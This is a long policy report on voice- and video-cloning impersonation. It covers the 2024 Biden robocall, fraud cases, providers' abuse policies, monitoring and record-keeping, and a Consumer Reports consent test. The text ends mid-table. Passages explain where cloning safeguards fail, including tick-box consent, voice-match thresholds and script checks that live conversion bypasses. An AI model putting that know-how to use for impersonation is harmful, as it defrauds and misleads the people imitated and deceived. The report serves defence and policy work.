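# What AI developers should do when their voice or video tools are used to impersonate someone

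## What developers are asked to do, and the 2024 Biden robocall

Voice cloning is the production of synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. The user supplies a recording of that person, often a short one, and types the words to be spoken. In many systems, one neural network converts the recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice's distinctive features, and a second turns the typed text into speech that matches those numbers. Engineers had to retrain older systems for each new speaker. Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues (2026), in *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, describe how this requirement disappeared. One system could mimic a new voice from a few seconds of audio, and later ones do so without retraining. A related technique, voice conversion, changes one person's speech into another person's voice. If it runs fast enough,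 a caller can use it to hold a conversation.

Video tools can similarly imitate a person's face. Some generate a whole scene from a written description. Others animate a photograph, or lay one person's face over another's in existing or live footage. Combined with a cloned voice, the imitation can be convincing even on a video call. Sharma and colleagues describe an attempt to deceive Ben Cardin, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, in which the attackers appeared on a live call as the Ukrainian diplomat Dmytro Kuleba, whom Cardin knew. Both the picture and the voice seemed authentic, and the call raised suspicion only when the supposed Kuleba began asking politically charged questions about US elections.

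The demands on developers concern impersonation, which means using a synthetic voice or image to make others believe a real person is speaking or acting. Few people ask developers to stop making the tools, because the same tools narrate audiobooks, dub films and give a voice back to people who have lost theirs.

### Who is involved, and what the developer can control

An incident usually has six parties. The developer, such as the voice company ElevenLabs, builds the voice or video model. A reseller offers that model to its own customers inside another product. The user makes the clip, and a phone carrier or online platform delivers it. The last two parties are the person impersonated and the person deceived, who loses money or receives false information about an election. These two suffer most of the harm, but they typically have no account with the developer and never agreed to its terms.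 More than one person may also share the user's role, with one making the clip, another paying for it and a third sending it out.

What a developer can do about any of this depends on how it has released the model.

A hosted service runs on the developer's own computers, and people use it through a website or an app. The developer can see the account, payment details, uploaded voice sample, typed text and finished audio. It can refuse a request before generating any audio and close the account afterwards.

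A programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The developer still runs the model and can refuse a request, but its customer is the reseller. The developer's records may show the request of the person who typed the words only as one of millions from that reseller. To find that person, the developer also needs the reseller's records. If it cuts the reseller off, all of the reseller's innocent customers lose the service too.

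With open weights, the developer publishes the model's files and anyone can download and run them. Sharma and colleagues name Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS as libraries that people commonly run on their own machines. The developer has no accounts to suspend or logs to search, and it cannot recall the copies. It has nearly all its influence before release, when it decides what the model can do, whether to build in a watermark (a signal hidden in the audio that a matching detector can find), and whether to publish at all. A capable user can often remove the watermark. It therefore makes little sense to hold all developers to one list of duties after an incident, because some gave up the means to perform those duties when they released their models.

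### Four sources of duty, and the steps of a response

People who write that a company "should" have acted may have any of four things in mind.

One source of these demands is law, which binds the company whether or not it agrees. Sharma and colleagues read the European Union's data protection regulation as forbidding replication of a person's voice without consent or another legal ground, and they note that the EU's AI Act requires systems that interact with people to disclose that they are AI. In the United States they single out the NO FAKES Act, which would make companies liable for unauthorised digital replicas of a person but was still a bill, and so not binding, when they reviewed it.

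Another is contract, including the usage policies that companies publish. In January 2024 ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians and other public figures if listeners could clearly tell that the clip was parody. Such a policy consists mainly of promises the user makes to the company. The company can close the account of a user who breaks them, but the person impersonated is not a party to the agreement and may have no way to enforce it. A consumer-protection agency can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception, which is one way a policy can gain legal force.

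A voluntary pledge is a commitment to the public that no customer or court enforces. On 16 February 2024, less than four weeks after the New Hampshire calls, twenty technology companies, including ElevenLabs, signed an accord of this kind at the Munich Security Conference. They pledged to counter deceptive AI content in that year's elections, but the accord contained no penalties for companies that failed to do so.

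The remaining arguments are moral ones about what a company owes even where no rule or promise exists. Sharma and colleagues argue that because voice companies profit from a product whose harms fall on strangers, they should pay a share of voice revenue into a fund for tracing clips and helping victims. They also suggest holding money in escrow until providers of realistic cloning meet audited standards, including standards for complaint handling. Political pressure often relies on moral argument too. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED to ask how they deter scammers, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). She pressed the companies to do more, but her letters created no new obligation.

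Put in order, the steps that these sources demand of a developer run as follows.

1. Publish rules on whose voice and likeness users may copy, and on what happens to those who break them.
2. Watch for forbidden uses by checking accounts, inputs and outputs, and give outsiders a way to report them.
3. Establish whether the company's model produced a suspect clip (attribution) and, if it did, which customer account made it (account tracing).
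4. Contain the misuse by suspending the account, blocking the voice or, in a serious case, withdrawing the feature or the model.
5. Help platforms and phone carriers stop the clip from circulating.
6. Preserve the evidence, decide whether to refer the user to the police, and deal with the person impersonated.
7. Tell the public and regulators what happened.
8. Answer for any failure, in court if need be.

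Real incidents do not follow this order. A company has to start preserving evidence at the first credible report, because closing an account and deleting its contents may destroy the only record of who made the clip.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-documented test of these steps came in the 2024 US presidential primaries. Two days before New Hampshire voted, many voters there received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. *Catching the Next Biden Deepfake Robocall* (Shahbuddin, 2024) quotes the call, which urged Democrats to "save your vote for the November election" and told them that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans elect Donald Trump. The premise was false, since people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

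Shahbuddin works for Pindrop, which sells software for detecting voice fraud. Pindrop attributed the audio to ElevenLabs' technology after comparing it with samples from more than 100 speech systems. Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported that finding in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account*. They also reported, citing one unnamed person familiar with the matter, that ElevenLabs had suspended the account. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024) dates the report to 26 January.

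| Date | Event | Relation to the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2024 | Voters receive the calls | Two days before |
| 22 January 2024 | The state attorney general's office gives Bloomberg News a copy of the recording | One day before |
| 23 January 2024 | New Hampshire holds its primary | The vote |
| 26 January 2024 | Bloomberg reports Pindrop's attribution and the account suspension | Three days after |
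| 6 February 2024 | The attorney general names Life Corporation, a Texas company, as the source of the calls, and Lingo Telecom as a carrier | Two weeks after |
| 8 February 2024 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, rules that AI-generated voices fall under existing robocall law | 16 days after |
| 23 February 2024 | Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, tells NBC News of making the audio for the political consultant Steve Kramer, who soon admits commissioning it | One month after |
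| May 2024 | New Hampshire prosecutors charge Kramer; the FCC proposes a $6 million fine | Four months after |
| August 2024 | Lingo Telecom agrees to pay the FCC $1 million | Seven months after |
| September 2024 | The FCC makes Kramer's fine final | Eight months after |
| June 2025 | A jury acquits Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate | 17 months after |
| Later in 2025 | In a civil suit that the League of Women Voters and several voters had brought, a federal court orders Kramer to pay three of the voters | Nearly two years after |

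State officials and journalists took every step that is publicly known to have come before the vote. ElevenLabs learned of Pindrop's findings during the week of the primary and had made the suspension by 26 January. The exact date of either event is not public, so the company may have acted within hours of hearing from Pindrop.

A faster response would not have helped the voters much, because they had already received the calls on the 21st. Only the developer's first two steps could have prevented the harm, either through a rule that kept Biden's voice out of the cloning tool or a check that caught the script. ElevenLabs' parody exception did not cover this clip, but it did mean that users could clone politicians' voices. In an interview the week before, chief executive Mati Staniszewski had said that the company would remove audio that impersonated people without permission. He also said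 that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation, and that 99 percent of the uses it saw were "in a positive realm". The service had generated more than 100 years of audio over the previous twelve months. If even one percent of that was harmful, five people would have had more than a year of continuous audio to deal with.

The later steps are harder to judge because ElevenLabs said so little. It told Bloomberg that it could not comment on specific incidents. News of the suspension therefore came from a source who asked for anonymity because the information was not public. ElevenLabs required a credit card for voice cloning, so it probably held a payment record pointing to the account holder. Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether it gave that record to the New Hampshire investigators. Four weeks passed before the public learned from Carpenter who had made the recording.

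Even a successful account suspension has limited effect when one person makes the audio and another organises its use. If Carpenter made the audio, as he told NBC News, the suspended user was a contractor. Kramer, who commissioned the clip, could have hired someone else the next day.

The penalties went to the caller and the carrier. The FCC fined Kramer under rules against falsifying caller ID, because the calls displayed the number of a former state Democratic Party chair, and Lingo paid a penalty for having vouched for that number. Both violations would have been the same if a human mimic had recorded the message. At his criminal trial, Kramer argued that the primary was not a real election because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that he meant the calls as a warning about AI. The verdict did not address what a developer is obliged to do, and none of these proceedings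 ended in a penalty for ElevenLabs.

### How large the problem is

No official figure measures fraud by cloned voice or generated video. The closest is the FBI's figure for scams that involved AI, to which victims reported losing more than $893 million in 2025. The Joint Economic Committee, which cited the figure when it published Hassan's letters, describes it as covering AI "in general", so it includes scams that used chatbot-written emails or fake photographs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, counts imposter scams, to which people reported losing $2.95 billion in 2024. That category covers impersonation but isn't limited to AI. It includes any caller who claims to be from a bank or a government office, and in most such calls nobody copies a particular person's voice.

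Both totals also depend on what victims report. Many never come forward, and those who do may not know whether the voice was synthetic. Hassan's letters describe a New York man sentenced to prison in June 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families by persuading them that a relative was in trouble. One victim recalled "my son's voice full of terror". The families believe the callers used AI, and they may well be right, but a frightened parent's impression of a voice on a bad phone line is weak evidence of how it was made. Neither total shows which company's tool the criminals used, or whether they used a company's service at all. The committee's release also repeats a forecast that generative AI could enable up to $40 billion a year in US fraud losses by 2027. That forecast too covers far more than voices, and none of these figures includes harm to voters.

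Sharma and colleagues instead sorted incidents by kind. They searched four collections of incident reports, including those of the FTC and the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, for terms related to voice and generation. They found 734 candidates and kept 569 after manual review. They then added 2,221 Reddit posts and comments, and 1,067 reports of experienced or suspected misuse from 187 people in the United States. Two researchers coded the material and identified 82 specific risks, which they grouped under six headings.

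| Category | An example from the study |
|---|---|
| Privacy, safety and data protection | Harassers used ElevenLabs to imitate voice actors in posts that gave out home addresses |
| Authentication, cybersecurity and espionage | Applicants for remote technology jobs faked their voices in interviews and used stolen identities |
| Information integrity and authenticity | Doctored clips had the footballer Lionel Messi endorsing Javier Milei before Argentina's presidential election |
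| Individual rights, labour and commercial integrity | Two voice actors sued the startup Lovo, alleging that it cloned and sold their voices |
| Platform governance | A digital marketplace sold audio from a free voice generator without crediting the source |
| Psychological and social harm | Criminals posed as Chinese police to coerce and extort students in the United States |

Impersonation to commit fraud or influence elections falls under several of these headings, while the labour disputes mostly concern how developers obtain voices. Members of the general public were the victims in 235 of the 569 database incidents, more than high-profile individuals (150), celebrities (112) or voice actors (61). This matters when a company's main safeguard is a list of famous voices it refuses to clone. The counts cannot show how common each harm is, though, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that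 they do. Incident databases collect what people report, and 96 of the 187 volunteers were voice actors.

The researchers' most important finding for developers is that the technology used in most incidents was unknown. In some incidents, they could name the commercial services involved, such as ElevenLabs, Uberduck and Jammable.

### Three cases from autumn 2026

That pattern held in three cases the press reported in October and November 2026. The reports do not name the software used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer could have responded, or whether it did. Investigators may know more than they have published.

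In the smallest case, Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported that scammers left a resident of Osceola County, Florida, a voicemail in the cloned voice of Steve Moser of the county sheriff's office, and also used his picture. Cole calls Moser the sheriff but also quotes Chris Blackmon as sheriff, and Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, describes the voice as a real deputy's. Moser was therefore probably a more junior officer, which would make him less likely to be on any list of protected voices. Impersonating a police officer is a felony in Florida, but that law covers the caller rather than the developer of the tool.

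In Mexico, authorities arrested Luis Miranda Contreras, a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, along with family members and a bodyguard. According to Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026), investigators allege that the group used AI tools to pose on the phone as Supreme Court justices, governors and officials of the presidency to obtain contracts and public money. The Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, instead describes the judges and governors as the victims of the extortion. Aristegui's account is more detailed and fits the method better. The authorities trace the group's income to at least 2021, but it is not clear when the cloning began.

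In the largest case, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment on 5 November accusing Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking about $129 million from companies by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An employee, often in the accounts department, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. The defendants then called by phone or video, using AI to mimic the executive's voice and sometimes the face. Next, they referred the employee to a lawyer at a major firm, whom they also impersonated, for wire transfer instructions. Soall worked from a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, which Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million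 deepfake fraud*, says was meant to stop victims from talking to their colleagues. The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, and its victims included hospital systems in Missouri and California and a bank in Rhode Island.

These are allegations, and extradition requests for all three defendants are pending. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes that the prosecutors' press release does not identify the tools. Unlike the New Hampshire recording, a live call also leaves no clip for a developer to examine unless someone on the line recorded it.

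## What providers' abuse policies promise

A developer's response to impersonation starts before any incident, with published rules on what customers may not make. Companies call these rules a usage policy, a prohibited use policy or a code of conduct. Most cover subjects from weapons to gambling and give only a line or two to copying a real person's voice or face, so whether a clip breaks the rules depends on a few words.

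### Which impersonations the rules forbid

A company can define forbidden impersonation by lack of consent or by deception, and Google relies mainly on deception. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified on 17 December 2024, bars users from impersonating anyone, living or dead, "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive". A user who labels a clip as synthetic complies with that rule even if the person impersonated never consented, although a separate clause forbids using biometric data without any consent the law requires.

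Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* (version 2.0, 1 April 2025) bars customers from impersonating anyone without "explicit and valid consent" and from simulating politicians or government officials "even with their consent". Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) shows that the company still applied the code in June 2026, including to other companies' models on its Azure cloud. The ban on simulating politicians spares Microsoft from checking whether a campaign really gave permission, but it also rules out harmless uses, such as a mayor with a speech disability using a synthetic version of her own voice. The Montreal music company LANDR has a similar ban on imitating candidates and elected officials in its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*, last updated in January 2026.

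OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, combine the two tests. They forbid using a person's image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule depends on the likely effect of a clip, so OpenAI does not have to prove what the user intended. Another rule bans impersonation outright, along with fraud and scams, and a third bans election interference and "demobilization activities", meaning efforts to keep people from voting. The New Hampshire call would have broken all three rules.

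Synthesia sells videos in which a digital presenter, or avatar, reads the customer's script. Its undated *Acceptable Use Policy* bans impersonation that is likely to mislead, but only "where such content is produced by non-enterprise Service plans". Read literally, this exempts the company's largest customers, who use enterprise plans. The policy still bans them from committing fraud, stealing identities and violating a person's right of publicity, so an enterprise customer who cloned a chief executive to steal money would break it. The exemption matters more for misleading clips that fall short of fraud.

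Voice-Swap's *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), in force since 4 August 2026, is the most detailed. Users of this voice-cloning service may not represent, without lawful authority, that someone "said, sang, endorsed, approved or did something they did not". They also may not use it to defeat a bank's voice authentication, or to misrepresent a candidate or election official in a way likely to mislead people about a vote.

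ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 October 2026, treats an attempted violation as a violation, so the company can suspend a user even if its filters blocked the request. The February version of ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) allowed users to clone their own voice or one they were "authorized to share".

A consent rule also needs a way to establish consent. OpenAI's safeguards for its Sora 2 video model required people who uploaded photographs of others to attest that they had permission, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A fraudster can attest falsely. Microsoft requires more of customers whose products let the public create synthetic voices. Each speaker must read a newly generated script inside the product and record a statement of consent, which Microsoft can compare with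 the voice sample. Microsoft does not accept old recordings, so a fraudster cannot use a clip from a victim's social media. Practice varies widely, and Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

### Room for satire

Every company that allows parody attaches a condition about deception. ElevenLabs' January 2024 rule required that listeners could clearly tell it was parody. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for artistic, educational or documentary work. OpenAI has no express exception, although an obvious joke is unlikely to "confuse authenticity". Microsoft's enterprise code has none either, but its *Policies* for consumer products allow for art and newsgathering. Voice-Swap permits "authorised" parody, which may be little help to satirists because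 they rarely have their targets' permission.

Synthesia's *Platform Integrity*, an older guide for moderators and customers, permits satire that impersonates celebrities but also forbids using any avatar to impersonate a public or private individual. *Impersonation*, by Diaz-Gomes, gives a clearer rule. Customers may make satire, parody or tributes with a personal, studio or synthetic avatar, but not with the stock avatars that Synthesia bases on actors, and the content must not leave viewers thinking it is genuine.

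To apply any of these exceptions, the company has to judge a clip when the user makes it. The same audio can be an obvious joke on a comedian's channel and a convincing fraud over the phone, where nobody sees the caption.

The table compares the six policies on the remaining points. "Not stated" means that the policy itself contains no rule on that point, though the company's other contracts may.

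| Provider and date of policy | Satire | Form for the person imitated | Appeal against sanctions | Resellers | Referral to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, 9 October 2026 | Clear parody, under the January 2024 rule | Yes, for voices | Yes | Policy applies to them and their users | Optional in the policy, promised on the safety page |
| OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | No express exception | General misuse report | Yes | Some need prior approval | Promises reports only on child abuse, to a US clearing house |
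| Google, 17 December 2024 | Possible artistic exception | Yes, for images and video | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft, 1 April 2025 | No exception in the enterprise code | General portal, meant for customers | Not stated | Customers must build in safeguards | Not stated |
| Synthesia, undated | Yes, with some avatars | Not stated | Not stated | No reselling | Not stated |
| Voice-Swap, 4 August 2026 | "Authorised" parody | General report | Not stated | Business customers answer for their clients | Optional |

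### Complaints, sanctions and appeals

ElevenLabs lets anyone report content that seems to break its policy. People who believe someone has used their voice without consent can file a separate "Unauthorized Use of Voice" report. This form suits people who have no account and don't know which of the company's rules the user broke.

Google has a comparable form for faces, but with many conditions. The person complaining must be an adult with a personal Google account, live in a region where the company offers selfie verification, and pass that check. The form accepts an image, or a video of 4 to 60 seconds, made with the Gemini app. It does not accept audio. If Google's automated system classifies the file as not made by its AI, the person cannot submit the complaint. These checks probably deter false claims, and they keep one person from complaining in another's name. But if the system is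 wrong, it blocks a valid complaint before any employee sees it.

Reporting forms designed for online content work poorly for phone fraud. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* tells people to supply the content's web address. The company cannot process a report without one, and someone who heard a cloned voice on a call has no address to give.

Every company reserves the right to restrict or close an account, but they differ on when they will do so. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, promises notifications for a confirmed violation and warns that repeated ones may lead to restrictions. That is a mild response to impersonation, where a single clip can do all the damage. Synthesia may suspend a user for one violation if it was deliberate or poses a credible risk of harm. Voice-Swap may act before it finishes investigating, which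 is the only useful time to act when a fraud is under way. ElevenLabs appears to have softened its wording. An earlier safety page, written around the 2024 elections, said "We permanently ban users who violate our policies." The current page reserves bans for "persistent or serious violators". The newer rule is fairer to a user who makes one careless mistake, and it gives the company more discretion over everyone else.

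ElevenLabs, OpenAI and Google all offer appeals, which mainly serve customers who have lost access. The EU's law on online services goes further. ElevenLabs' *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page says that anyone can report illegal content without logging in, and that the company must give reasons to a user whose account it restricts. The earlier safety page also gave people in the EU a form for appealing the outcome of an illegal-content report, so a complainant could challenge a refusal to act. The October 2026 policy invites appeals against "an enforcement decision", but it is unclear whether that includes a decision to do nothing.

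### How far the rules reach through resellers

The October 2026 policy applies to everyone who uses ElevenLabs' services "directly, through an authorized reseller", or through a product that someone else built with its technology. It also covers offline, on-device and on-premises use, where the model runs on the customer's own equipment and ElevenLabs may never receive the typed text or the finished audio. ElevenLabs would have a right to act on a violation in those cases, but would probably need the customer or a victim to report it.

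ElevenLabs' *OEM Terms* (28 February 2025) govern resellers, which are companies that bundle its speech tools into their own products. A reseller must hold its customers to restrictions at least as strict as ElevenLabs' own. It must promptly report any unauthorised use it learns of, and it may not let its customers resell the service again. ElevenLabs can directly enforce the reseller's contract with an end user. It may inspect the reseller's compliance once a year on ten business days' notice, or more often after finding a serious breach.

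These terms would help ElevenLabs discipline a careless reseller, but they are less useful in the first hours of a fraud. Ten business days is far too long to wait for records, and the terms do not expressly require the reseller to log which end user made which clip. The clause on suspending an individual end user covers harm to the service or to ElevenLabs' other customers, but does not mention harm to the public.

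ElevenLabs' *ElevenAPI Terms*, dated 24 August 2026, partly close that gap for customers who connect through the programming interface. ElevenLabs may suspend their access for breaking the Prohibited Use Policy, with advance notice "where practicable". It may also disable a single credential, the digital key that identifies a customer's software, without the notice periods that apply to a whole account. The terms attribute every request to the account whose credential made it, so a reseller is responsible under the contract for a fraudster's requests made with its credential, even if it has had no contact with the fraudster.

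ElevenLabs sets stricter rules for its automated phone agents. Its *ElevenAgents Terms* (9 October 2026) require customers to tell people that they are dealing with AI and to name the business behind each outgoing call at the start of the call. Where the law requires consent to a call, customers must keep proof of it for at least five years. A call like the one in New Hampshire would breach these terms within seconds, but the terms do not cover a user who generates a clip and plays it through another company's dialling system.

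Other providers rely more on their business customers to prevent abuse. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for applications that only use a model to power a feature. Those applications are still subject to the usage policies, which are part of OpenAI's *Business Terms*. Microsoft requires its customers to look for fraudulent behaviour when people open accounts and to run their own channels for abuse reports. The quality of those checks then depends on the business that deals with the user.

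### Whether the company will go to the police

Under its policy, ElevenLabs "may preserve, disclose, or report information to law enforcement, regulators", or other authorities where the law requires, or where it believes this is "necessary to prevent or respond to a serious risk of offline harm". The company is firmer on its safety page, *Safety*: "We refer criminal and other illegal activity to law enforcement."

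The safety page describes a practice without exceptions, but the policy leaves the decision to the company, and its limits are unclear. "Offline harm" clearly covers a kidnapping threat. It might also cover a fraudulent bank transfer, or false information that keeps people from voting. In the case of the transfer, it is unclear whether a "risk" remains once the money has gone. The clause also makes preservation optional.

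The Prohibited Use Policy is the safer guide to what ElevenLabs has bound itself to do, because the February 2026 terms named it as part of the contract and did not name the safety page. The page's promise may still have legal weight as a public statement to consumers. The earlier safety page took a position between the policy and the later page. It promised to cooperate with the authorities and to report illegal activity "in appropriate cases".

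ElevenLabs' current safety policy plainly promises police referral. *Content Safety Review and Account Enforcement* (2026), from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, lists a change on 21 May 2026 that removed the mention of it. ElevenLabs may well have edited the page in May, but there are good reasons to doubt the reported removal. The same record gives the number of changes to the clause as zero. The supposed original wording refers to "ElevenLabs", while the company's own pages use "we", so it looks like a summary that ConductAtlas mistook for a quotation. ConductAtlas also labels its profile of the company as written by a model and not checked by a person.

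None of the other five providers' policies makes a comparable promise about impersonation. Voice-Swap reserves the right to report matters to platforms, regulators and police, and OpenAI commits to reporting externally only for child sexual abuse. A promise to report every suspected violation would not necessarily be better, because the company would also hand over innocent users' data.

### What a policy does and what it leaves open

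An abuse policy lets a company close an account without waiting for a court to find that a crime took place. It also gives everyone else a standard for judging the company. Because ElevenLabs had published a rule on parody, for instance, critics of its handling of the Biden clip could argue about whether the company had followed that rule, as well as what the rule should have been.

ElevenLabs states on its safety page that it actively monitors its platform, but its February 2026 terms disclaim "any duty or obligation" to monitor content. The company does monitor, but it has tried to avoid a contractual duty to do so. LANDR's policy is blunter about third parties, giving them no rights and no reasonable expectation that "objectionable material will be promptly removed".

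None of the six policies sets a deadline for answering a report of impersonation. In New Hampshire, a response that took three days would have come after the vote. None commits the company to telling the person imitated what it found. Google warns people who use its likeness form that it cannot update them on the investigation and that they cannot use the form to request removal of the clip. The policies also don't commit the companies to publishing how many impersonation complaints they receive and uphold. ElevenLabs does publish transparency reports on its moderation in the EU, where the law requires them.

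### The clauses of a complete policy

Voice-Swap's policy is the most complete, but like the others, it leaves most of the company's own duties optional. A complete policy would contain the following clauses, several of which already appear in at least one provider's policy.

1. A ban on imitating any real person, famous or not, without consent and in a way likely to mislead. It would apply to every type of account and would cover failed attempts.
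2. An exception for satire that requires the disclosure to be part of the clip itself, so that a listener on the phone hears it too.
3. A reporting route open to people without an account, with a separate form for the person imitated. The form would accept audio, and would also accept the time and number of a call when no recording exists.
4. Deadlines for acknowledging a report and deciding on it, with a much shorter one for a fraud in progress or an imminent election.
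5. A power to suspend first and investigate afterwards, paired with an appeal for the user and a review for a complainant whose report the company rejects.
6. A requirement that resellers impose the same rules, record which customer made each clip, and answer urgent requests within hours.
7. A duty on the company to preserve the account details, voice sample, text and output once it receives a credible report. Voice-Swap already demands that its users preserve relevant records when they discover misuse, but only says that it "may" do so itself.
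8. A statement of which cases the company will refer to the police and which it will decide individually, in the same words wherever the company describes its practice.
9. A commitment to tell the person imitated the outcome, as far as privacy law allows.
10. Regular public figures on impersonation reports, response times, suspensions and successful appeals, covering all countries where the company operates.

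## Watching for misuse and receiving reports

A company can't enforce its usage policy until it learns that someone has broken it. Its own checks can stop a clip before anyone hears it, but they can't show what a user does with the audio afterwards. People outside the company see the resulting harm, though they usually report it after it has begun and often don't know which company's tool the impersonator used.

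### What the provider can check itself

A hosted service can start by checking the voice sample against a list of blocked voices. Software compares the sample with a stored profile of each protected person's voice and refuses the request if the match is close enough. Accepting loose matches will block people who merely sound like a senator, but requiring close ones will miss poor recordings of the real senator. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that its list covers hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. To protect everyone else, the company has to check that the speaker agreed to have their voice cloned.

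Providers can also check the script for signs of fraud. The simplest method is to search the typed text for phrases common in scams. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, can assess a whole passage, such as an urgent request for bail money from someone who claims to be a relative. Both methods can flag harmless scripts, such as a crime drama or a bank's fraud-awareness video, because they contain the same words as real scams. In live voice conversion, the user speaks instead of typing, so the provider has no script to check unless it transcribes the call as it happens.

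Script checks can catch one kind of fraud that voice checks cannot. A scammer who claims to be from the tax office can use a stock voice from the provider's library instead of copying a real person's.

An account's behaviour can be suspicious even when every clip looks harmless. For example, a day-old account might clone several unrelated voices, repeatedly make requests that the tool refuses, and pay with a card previously used on an account the company closed. These signals also help the company recognise banned users who return, which Senator Hassan asked about in her April 2026 letters.

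A developer that has released open weights can do none of this, although it can publish safeguards for others to adopt. *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025), from Hugging Face, which hosts open models, proposes a "voice consent gate" and supplies example code. The gate protects people only if whoever builds the service includes it.

### What outsiders can report

Some outside reports help much more than others. A security researcher may bring a recording and a technical comparison, as Pindrop did in New Hampshire. A journalist may have a copy of the clip, and a journalist's deadline tends to get a company's attention. Platforms know which accounts posted a clip and how fast it is spreading, and the police may have call records or a suspect's computer.

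Victims know the least about the tool. In February 2024 Consumer Reports asked people across the United States whether a scammer had called them in the voice of someone they knew. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, quotes seven of the replies. One came from someone with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence who fell for a call in a nephew's voice. None of the seven respondents named the software, and they had no reason to know it.

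In another of these cases, a New York grandparent went to the bank for $5,000 after a call from someone posing as their grandson. The teller said it was a scam, but the grandparent did not believe it. Bank staff may recognise a fraud before the customer does, so a provider that wants early warnings needs to let banks report misuse, as well as the people imitated.

A developer may receive few complaints even when its tools are widely misused. In *The AI Deception Machine*, testimony for the Consumer Federation of America, Winters (2026) puts the losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 at $20.87 billion and the true cost of online scams at up to $148.2 billion. Both figures cover scams of every kind, and the larger one is an estimate by a group campaigning for tighter rules. According to IT Brew, a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee found that a quarter of 7,000 people had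 experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. But respondents could rarely have known whether the voice was AI-generated, and several may have been thinking of the same victim.

### Records that later steps depend on

When a company receives a credible report, it needs to find the request that produced the clip and the person who made that request. It can do this only if it was already keeping the right records.

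| Record | What it allows later | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name and any identity document | Connects the account to a person | Identity thieves value stored documents |
| Payment details | Give a lead when the name is false, and link accounts that share a card | End anonymous use, including by people with good reasons for it |
| Source recording and proof of consent | Show whose voice the user copied and whether that person agreed | The company holds voice data on someone who may never have agreed |
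| Script | Shows what the user wanted the voice to say | May contain private letters, medical details or unpublished work |
| Output, or a fingerprint of it | Matches a suspect clip to one request | Full audio is as sensitive as the script; a fingerprint reveals much less |
| Time, internet address and access credential | Narrow the search and identify a reseller | Show when, and roughly where, someone used the service |

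A fingerprint is a short code computed from the audio. An exact fingerprint identifies only an unaltered copy of the file, so it is of little use for a recording of a phone call. An acoustic fingerprint tolerates compression and noise, but it can match the wrong clip.

Providers disagree about how much proof of identity to require. Consumer Reports recommends that companies collect users' credit card information, names and email addresses so that they can trace fraudulent audio to a user. Requiring a card asks little of users, but a criminal may use a stolen one. Identity documents would give stronger evidence, but every user would have to submit them, including hobbyists and audiobook narrators. Microsoft focuses on the speaker, and its consent record includes the speaker's name, the company's name and the recording.

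Logging every script intrudes most on people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. The log is a transcript of their daily conversation. Storing source recordings creates another risk, because a thief could use them to clone the voices of thousands of people.

A reasonable compromise is to delete scripts and audio after a fixed period, keep fingerprints and payment records for longer, and suspend deletion for any account named in a credible report. The period cannot be very short. In New Hampshire, 33 days passed after the robocalls before Paul Carpenter said publicly that he had made the recording. If nobody had identified the tool sooner, a company that deleted everything after 30 days could not have checked his story against its records.

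### The Consumer Reports test

Consumer Reports' March 2025 assessment is the best public comparison of what voice companies check before they make a clone. The researchers chose six companies that offered free or cheap tools and represented a range of practices. They tried to clone a colleague's voice with each product using publicly available audio, which is all a scammer would have. Brookman reports that they easily made a clone with four of the six, which only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the legal right to the voice.

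| Product | Consent check | Result | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | User's own statement | Cloned easily | $5 payment |
| Speechify | User's own statement | Cloned easily | Name, email or both; no charge |
| PlayHT | User's own statement | Cloned easily | Name, email or both; no charge |
| Lovo | User's own statement | Cloned easily | Name, email or both; no charge |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Check failed, but the clone was not "compelling" | $1 payment |
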